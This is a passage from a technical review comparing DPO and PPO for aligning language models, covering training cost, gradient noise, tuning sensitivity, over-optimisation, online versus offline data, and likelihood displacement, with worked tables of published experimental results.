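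Other estimates put the gap higher. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list DPO at 1.5 times the cost of SFT and PPO at four to eight times, but don't say how these figures were measured. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT of 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) The ratio depends heavily on response length, model sizes and how long each run lasts. DPO and PPO both need preference pairs, so the cost of collecting them doesn't favour either.

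Some newer reinforcement learning algorithms need less computation than PPO. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), for example, has no value network. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. But as Besta and colleagues point out, the policy still has to generate these responses during training, so DPO keeps its main computational advantage.

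### The missing normalising term

Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO's gradient estimates are noisy because of the sum $Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO, and that DPO avoids this source of noise.

That derivation restated RLHF's goal as minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the best policy, $\pi^*$. For a single prompt, this is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,h_\pi(x,y)\,\big]$$

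This is the usual RLHF objective with one extra term, $\beta \log Z(x)$. Leaving out this term doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how training proceeds.

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning samples a response and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative. Averaged over enough samples, these updates move the policy in the right direction, but an update from a single sample can move it in a very different one.

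In the earlier example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the best policy. But every response now has a large positive reward, so training strongly encourages whichever one the policy samples.

The table shows what this does at the start of training. Each entry is the estimated gradient for B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into B's probability. A positive entry means the update would make B more likely.

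| Sampled response | Chance of sampling it | Estimate from rewards of 11, 12 and 10 | Estimate after subtracting β log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −3.3 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.2 | −3.0 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | | 5.3 | 0.17 |

B is the best response, so its logit should rise, and on average it rises equally fast with or without the extra term. Without the term, however, 70% of individual samples lower the logit, and it would take more than 900 times as many samples to estimate the gradient as precisely.

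The size of the effect here comes from the arbitrary choice of 10. But the overall level of a real reward model's scores for a prompt is also arbitrary, because preference pairs do not determine it.

Since $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, PPO needs a substitute for the missing term. Rafailov and colleagues describe two substitutes. One is a trained value network, which can be hard to optimise. The other is the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the term from one sample. DPO needs neither, because the term cancels out of its loss.

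This source of noise is real, but the argument doesn't establish how much of it remains in a well-run PPO system. The value network is another component that can go wrong, but it is meant to remove most of the noise, and GRPO's group average does a similar job. Besta and colleagues describe a learned value network as a way to stabilise training, since it reduces the variance of the gradient and helps to work out which tokens deserve credit.

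### Training on data that doesn't move

PPO also has a feedback loop that DPO lacks. The policy generates its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse responses, which the next update then uses. As the policy changes, the value network's predictions start to go out of date, and the reward model has to score unfamiliar text, which it does unreliably.

DPO's preference pairs and their labels stay the same throughout training. The loss is therefore a fixed function of the policy's parameters, as in SFT, and a bad update does not degrade the data used for the next one.

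A fixed loss makes optimisation more predictable, but minimising it can still damage the model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL restraint is implicit. The formula for the best policy includes it, but DPO does not measure during training how far the policy's own responses have drifted from the reference model's. A PPO trainer measures this on every response it samples. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Raheja and Pochhi also cite evidence that it can over-optimise its implicit reward, so that the model gets worse as training continues, sometimes before the end of the first epoch.

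### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. The first measured how well each algorithm optimises the RLHF objective. A GPT-2 Large model had to continue the openings of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening.

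They then did 22 training runs with several algorithms, varying how strongly each run held the policy near the reference model. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

DPO even got more reward than versions of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores directly, for the same amount of drift. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for DPO as an optimiser, because both methods had the same goal and errors in a learned reward model can't explain the difference. However, the task was very easy by current standards, and the result depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO. They did try to improve it by normalising the rewards and adjusting its settings.

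The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 was used to compare each summary with one written by a person, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%.

Those were the results at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the output more random. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. This is useful in a finished model, but it isn't evidence that the training was more stable.

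People also compared the two models' summaries and chose DPO's 58% of the time, with a sampling error of about plus or minus six percentage points for 272 responses. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to pick the one that better covered the important points, and 54% when prompted to consider concision too. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices more closely, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But changing the prompt reversed the result, so a four-point lead over PPO is weak evidence that DPO is better.

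Rafailov and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar text by having them summarise news articles without further training. The gap between DPO and PPO was wider on these articles. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, while PPO's did so 26% of the time. At 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. PPO had trained on additional Reddit prompts that DPO hadn't seen, so one might have expected it to generalise better.

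The third task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant. The researchers trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to compare its replies with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset. Among the methods that needed little computation, only DPO produced replies that beat the preferred ones.

This result is weak evidence about how DPO compares with PPO, because the researchers had no working PPO model to test. They tried a publicly available one, but it did not beat the original Pythia with any prompt or temperature they tried. As a stand-in, they sampled 128 replies to each prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well or better, which is impressive because it generates only one reply.

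None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned $\beta$ and say their results may understate what DPO can do. But there is more doubt about whether PPO was tuned well, because it has many more settings to get wrong.

### How much PPO depends on its settings

Xu and colleagues began with a puzzle. DPO was producing many of the best results in academic comparisons, yet OpenAI and Anthropic had built their best-known chatbots with PPO. They suspected that academic versions of PPO were poorly configured, and found three changes that made a large difference:

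- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in each batch to have an average of zero and a standard spread, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.
- **Large batches** average the gradient over more responses. Xu and colleagues went from 64 responses to 512, which should reduce random error by a factor of nearly three.
- **A slowly updated reference model** follows the policy as a moving average of its parameters, where standard PPO keeps the reference frozen.

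They tested these on a dialogue task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and on two programming benchmarks, APPS and CodeContests, with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. A reward model that was not used in training scored the dialogue. The programming columns give the percentage of problems solved within five attempts on APPS and within 100 on CodeContests.

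| Model | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| + slowly updated reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 |

On APPS, basic PPO cut the SFT model's success rate on introductory problems by more than half. With all three changes, PPO improved on the SFT model and more than doubled its success rate on the hardest problems. These results support the view that PPO is fragile, since a plausible set-up can do serious harm, but they also show that the fragility can be fixed.

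The first two changes fit the noisy-gradient explanation, because they control the size of the updates and average out random error. The third instead lets the policy move further from the original SFT model than a frozen reference would, so part of the final gain comes from changing the objective rather than optimising it better.

In dialogue, basic PPO raised the score from 0.532 to 0.706, and the three changes together added only 0.012. The results therefore do not establish that better settings would have overturned DPO's narrow win on Reddit summaries, a task Xu and colleagues did not retest. They do show that PPO can work well on Anthropic's dialogue data, where Rafailov and colleagues had found no usable PPO model. With the improved settings, PPO also outperformed DPO in Xu and colleagues' direct comparisons.

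### Where DPO is sensitive

Xu and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for both methods on the dialogue task.

| β | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 |

DPO was more stable than PPO on this test. Its score barely changed, while PPO's dropped sharply at the highest value. However, DPO's best score was below PPO's worst.

Xu and colleagues tested a narrow range of values and used the same learning rate for every DPO run. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and $\beta$ together on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They rated the results partly with Elo scores, which convert wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons into ratings on a single scale.

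For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 settings were about 295 Elo points apart. With that gap, the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons. The best DPO model was only 176 points above the SFT model it started from, so the worst setting left the model worse than before DPO. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

The loss was a poor predictor of this. Mahadik and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, then measured how far the resulting model fell short on chat benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (the best available setting) to 1 (the worst). The average shortfall was 0.62, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst of all. Comparing only runs with the same $\beta$ didn't solve the problem, since the relation between loss and benchmark results still varied from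 clearly positive to clearly negative across model sizes. The loss curve of a DPO run can therefore look good while the model gets worse.

Settings that worked well in one case also didn't reliably work in another. The combination that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of those compared for the 4-billion-parameter one. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst for another. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but better on tests of knowledge and reasoning with a rate five times higher.

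The number of epochs matters too. Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO's dialogue performance peak quickly and then decline slightly, and wondered whether this was over-optimisation. Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs on dialogue but stopped after one on code, because performance had already deteriorated. They ran PPO for 16 epochs on the same programming tasks and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

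Mahadik and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that DPO works well with hardly any tuning. They did not run PPO, however, so their results can't show which method is harder to tune. DPO needs relatively little compute, which makes it more practical to search for good settings, and some settings may not need a full-length run. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size.

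## What is lost by training on fixed pairs without a reward model

Even with good settings, DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. Its loss has no term for any other response, so it does not directly penalise the policy for making such a response more likely. PPO samples from the policy during training, so if a strange response becomes likely, PPO will soon generate it. The reward model will then score the response, and the trainer will subtract the KL penalty from the score.

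PPO usually does better than DPO when both use the same preference pairs. The margin is small on most general benchmarks and large on some programming tests. Researchers disagree about the reason, and the best-known theoretical argument is weaker for real language models than it first appears.

### A counterexample with three responses

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show that DPO can minimise its loss and still produce a bad policy. The example has three possible responses and a dataset with a single pair, in which $y_1$ was preferred to $y_2$.

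| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the preferred response $y_1$ probability $a$ and the rejected response $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if $a$ is small. The policy can therefore put 90% of its probability on a third response, $y_3$, that no labeller has compared with anything. The optimal RLHF policy cannot do this if $y_3$ has zero probability under the reference model.

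The example depends heavily on that zero probability, which real language models do not normally produce. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined when the reference model assigns a response zero probability.

Suppose the reference model instead gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The policy in the second row still has a DPO loss of zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it is now also the best RLHF policy for a reward function that scores $y_3$ about 0.84 points above $y_1$, and $y_2$ infinitely far below both. The single pair does not include $y_3$, so the data cannot rule out this reward function.

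Whether RLHF avoids the bad policy then depends on the score the reward model gives $y_3$. If it scores $y_3$ the same as $y_1$, and $y_2$ far lower, the best policy gives $y_3$ a probability of about 0.2%. If it wrongly scores $y_3$ one point above $y_1$, that probability rises to 98%. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were one in a million, the same mistake would raise its probability to only 4%. The KL penalty therefore offers only weak protection against an overrated response unless the reference model would almost never write it.

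Minimising the DPO loss can move nearly all the probability to responses outside the dataset, even when every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a policy with a separate parameter for each response and a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every dispreferred response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however little. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but does not change where the minimum lies.

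Real networks share parameters between responses, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, but an experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the effect can still appear. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight responses each, using data that covered only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

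### How much of the response space the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that Xu and colleagues' example lets the implicit reward be wrong by any amount. The example also assumes that labellers always prefer $y_1$, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example that makes neither assumption.

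Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both, the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.452. The remaining 9.5% can all go to a third response. The KL divergence is then infinite only if the reference probability of that response is zero. If it is one in a million, the same shift produces a divergence of only about 1, which is a penalty of 0.1 points of reward.

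Song and colleagues also give general guarantees, which depend on how well the reference model covers the responses that a policy might write. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the implicit reward's average squared error on responses from the reference model. RLHF has a similar guarantee, but its constant only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. RLHF's constant is therefore never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

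In a language model with a limited response length, a global constant always exists, but it is enormous. It must cover every possible policy, including one that always gives the same 200-token answer. If the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, $C$ must be more than $10^{60}$. A guarantee with such a large constant is useless, though that does not prove that DPO will fail. RLHF's constant can also be very large, because the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, as Song and colleagues note. Their result also requires a limit on the reward model's scores. If a reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. PPO systems commonly enforce a limit by clipping or normalising rewards.

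Song and colleagues tested the role of the KL penalty by adding one to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimisation (HyPO), samples responses from the policy during training and uses them only to measure and reduce the KL divergence, so it needs no reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had reached in earlier work with a similar set-up. The missing penalty therefore seems to explain only part of DPO's disadvantage.

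### Results on safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of expert judgements about the safety and helpfulness of responses. In each pair, they treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They used separate models to evaluate the results, and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, an existing model trained for the same purpose.

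| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
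| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the same further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The first DPO run trained on responses unlike those its starting model would write. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset reduced this mismatch and raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe helped further.

Dropping pairs in which both responses were safe made the model even safer but much less helpful. This is unsurprising, because those were the pairs whose labels depended on helpfulness.

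In iterated DPO, the model generates new responses after each round and a reward model labels them. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety by the second round, but its helpfulness score stayed around −3. PPO was almost perfectly safe without scoring so low on helpfulness, even when it started from the original Alpaca model.

The difference was smaller in dialogue. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. When GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the dataset's preferred replies, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

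The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten of those that passed the public tests.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

DPO trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one epoch, the model solved no problems, and much of its output was meaningless code.

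In these programming experiments, PPO and iterated DPO used test cases instead of a learned reward model to check whether programs were correct, which gave them nearly perfect feedback. The results therefore can't show the value of a learned reward model, but they do show that iterated DPO can fail even with good labels and fresh samples.

One possible reason can be seen in how Xu and colleagues built preference pairs for APPS, the other programming benchmark they used. The starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none was correct, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. So on hard problems, the preferred program was often one the model would not have written. Iterated DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, about four points below the SFT model, while PPO scored above the SFT model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, PPO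 also scored below SFT, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

### The gap on general benchmarks

A score of zero suggests that something in that DPO run broke the model, so the score is a poor guide to how DPO usually performs on code. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The table shows the average difference for each skill.

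| Skill | PPO score minus DPO score |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Average | +0.7 |

PPO's coding advantage appeared on every dataset, but its safety advantage came almost entirely from one, a set of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. On that dataset, the safety score fell from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain their gain in that category.

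Data affected the results far more than the algorithm did. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A developer with limited resources would probably gain more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

### Why fresh samples help

PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Two studies therefore kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses, which was either a fixed dataset (offline training) or the policy being trained (online training).

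In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the model towards a fixed margin between the two log-ratios. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original pairs in place of human judges. The researchers used these pairs for offline training and to fit a smaller preference model, which labelled new responses during online training.

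Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, with win rates falling as the divergence grew.

This is puzzling because online training has no additional information about human preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that training a reward model on preference pairs can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy cannot restore it.

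Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every response from the online runs, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This helped little on three of the four datasets but closed much of the gap on the fourth. Pairs written by a strong, fully trained policy did not help much either. Offline training worked better with responses close to what the starting model would write itself. In these experiments, then, good coverage was not enough, and the responses also needed to resemble the policy's own at the time it learned from them.

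Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO on Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model and an offline policy on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. Online DPO outperformed offline DPO with the same number of training steps and the same settings. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts from another dataset made almost no further difference.

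Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the second stage has to search only the policies that do well under that rule. DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more possibilities. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. They do not regard the explanation as proved, only as the one with the least evidence against it.

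Theory also suggests that a reward model can learn more accurately from the same comparisons. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) consider a task where a response's reward depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$. Training a reward model to select a few important features can reduce the error to about $(k\log d)/n$. If ten of 1,000 features matter, this is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. Ordinary reward-model training does not explicitly select features this way, so the practical advantage may be smaller.

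In this theory, if data is unlimited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. InstructGPT, which paired a small reward model with a very large policy, could be an example of the second case.

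None of these experiments includes GRPO, whose advantage over DPO could be larger or smaller than PPO's.

### Iterated DPO

If the trouble is that the data are old and written by another model, an obvious remedy is to replace them as training goes on. Iterated DPO does this in rounds:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a person or an automatic test chooses a better and a worse response.
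3. The developer runs DPO on the new pairs, usually with the latest policy as the new reference model.
4. The improved policy writes the responses for the next round.

The rounds can probably be fairly long, because slightly outdated responses seem to be good enough. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the saved online data a little did no harm, and performance fell significantly only when the shuffling was heavy.

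A round of online training can also improve a model already trained with DPO. Swamy and colleagues did this without new human labels by training the reward model on the original pairs. The gain remained when the SFT model had generated all the responses in those pairs and GPT-4o had chosen the winners.

Iterated DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity. The policy has to generate responses during training, which is the slow part of PPO, and in most versions the developer has to train a reward model. It still needs no value network, and the loss remains fixed within each round. But the policy can learn the reward model's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data.

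Fresh data does not remove every theoretical disadvantage of DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy network cannot represent the best policy and online DPO remains worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to make the two objectives agree.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked DPO models over several epochs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. With every base model they tried, the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best checkpoint.

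One cause is that most pairs are labelled only once, so the data contain no sign that another labeller might disagree. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the implicit rewards towards infinity.

Fisch and colleagues instead give training a finite target. They fit an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. The scores can be computed in advance, so the policy still doesn't have to generate responses during training. This method performed about as well as DPO on ordinary data and much better when the preference data were biased.

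DPO can also exploit superficial patterns in its dataset. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studied an inexpensive way of making preference pairs, in which a larger model always writes the preferred response and a smaller one writes the dispreferred response. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A classifier that used only headings, and guessed when both answers or neither had them, would identify the preferred response 75% of the time. A policy can learn the same shortcut without becoming more helpful.

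Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from two fixed models and, separately, on pairs from many models ranked by an AI judge. The pairs from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Yet the runs on fixed pairs had larger reward margins and more accurate implicit rewards, so they looked better by the usual training measures.

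Barla and colleagues' remedy, PEPO, splits the preference data into parts and trains a small DPO adapter on each. It then puts the resulting models on a common scale and makes each response's probability proportional to the lowest that any model gives it, which favours responses on which the models agree. If one model gives a strange response a probability of 40% but another gives it 1%, the combined policy uses the 1%.

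With two or three adapters, win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. PEPO's best win rate against the starting model was 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier remedies. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's policy can perform comparably to any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if other responses are missing from the data.

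The proof for PEPO applies only to problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the main experiments use a faster approximation of the method. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO, and using too many adapters leaves each with too little data. It also produces a combination of models rather than a single one, so it is a poor fit for pipelines with a later training stage.

### Losing a separate scorer

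In practice, DPO's implicit reward learns preferences less accurately than an explicit reward model does, although in theory it can represent any preferences that the explicit model can. Tang and colleagues' preference models correctly classified about 70% to 90% of their training pairs, depending on the task, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70%. But the preference models had an advantage because they could read both responses together.

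Swamy and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using reward models that score one response at a time. These were still more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs, and a version of DPO without the reference model had an accuracy between the two. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

A plausible reason is that a reward model can process a whole response before scoring it, while DPO's implicit reward has to be a sum of log-ratios for individual tokens. The trained model's probabilities in those ratios also determine what text it generates.

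Tang and colleagues found little relation between how well their offline policies classified pairs and how often those policies' own responses won, so better ranking does not necessarily lead to better writing.

Without a separate reward model, developers also lose a scorer they can test and adjust. Before starting PPO, a developer can test the reward model on new comparisons, look for responses that it scores too highly, and retrain it. During training, the developer can limit its scores or combine several reward models. Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularise and understand, though their experiments test the robustness of the resulting policies, not whether people understand the reward model.

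With DPO, there is no reward model to test before training the policy. The trained policy's implicit reward is easy to compute for any response, but it is not an independent check because it measures how much more likely DPO has made that response. A response that DPO has made much more likely by mistake therefore also has a high implicit reward.

Testing a reward model in advance also has limits, because a better test score does not necessarily lead to a better policy. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on a wider mix of data, its score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy that PPO trained with it did slightly worse on average, scoring 61.6 compared with 62.2.

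### DPO's place in current training pipelines

These weaknesses matter less if DPO is not the final training stage. Curci and colleagues say DPO is still highly relevant because it costs less than training on fresh samples, works well on tasks where no program can check the answer, and gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone.

Olmo 3, a family of open models, was trained with SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its developers made some DPO pairs with a larger and a smaller model and others with an AI judge, and found that the two kinds complemented each other. The InternVL team also put an offline preference stage before an online one in InternVL3.5, a successor to InternVL2.5.

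When online training follows DPO, DPO can first bring the policy closer to what people prefer with little compute, and the online stage can then sample responses missing from the fixed data. The online stage has become especially important for reasoning models. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both relied on reinforcement learning with the model's own samples.

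## Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of the responses that labellers preferred. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls by a larger factor.

The table below continues the earlier worked example, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The last column shows a new policy, which lowers both.

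| | Reference model | Policy from the earlier example | Policy that lowers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −40 | −38 | −44 |
| Log-probability, dispreferred | −38 | −41 | −49 |
| Log-ratios | 0 and 0 | +2 and −3 | −4 and −11 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.403 |

The policy that lowers both probabilities has the lower loss, although the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely than at the start, because the dispreferred response has become about 60,000 times less likely. The margin also looks good, so a developer would notice the problem only by checking the preferred response's own implicit reward, which has fallen to −0.4.

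*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training set while the loss improves. Any probability that the preferred and rejected responses lose between them goes to other responses.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues studied where the probability goes in the simplest case of DPO, where each answer is a single token. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers.

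| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
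| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When a model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the probability that "Yes" lost went to other ways of writing the same word. This does no harm, because the variants differ only in capitals or a leading space, though the model treats them as separate tokens. When the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply, so training moved the model towards the opposite of the intended answer.

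These figures are the largest falls at any point in training, so the probability may have partly recovered by the end. But the experiment shows that the fall doesn't require conflicts between training examples, responses with many tokens, a network too small for the task, or initial SFT, all of which other researchers had proposed as causes. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a single example with one-token responses, and the results were similar without SFT.

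### How similar responses pull each other down

If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, a small DPO step on a single pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

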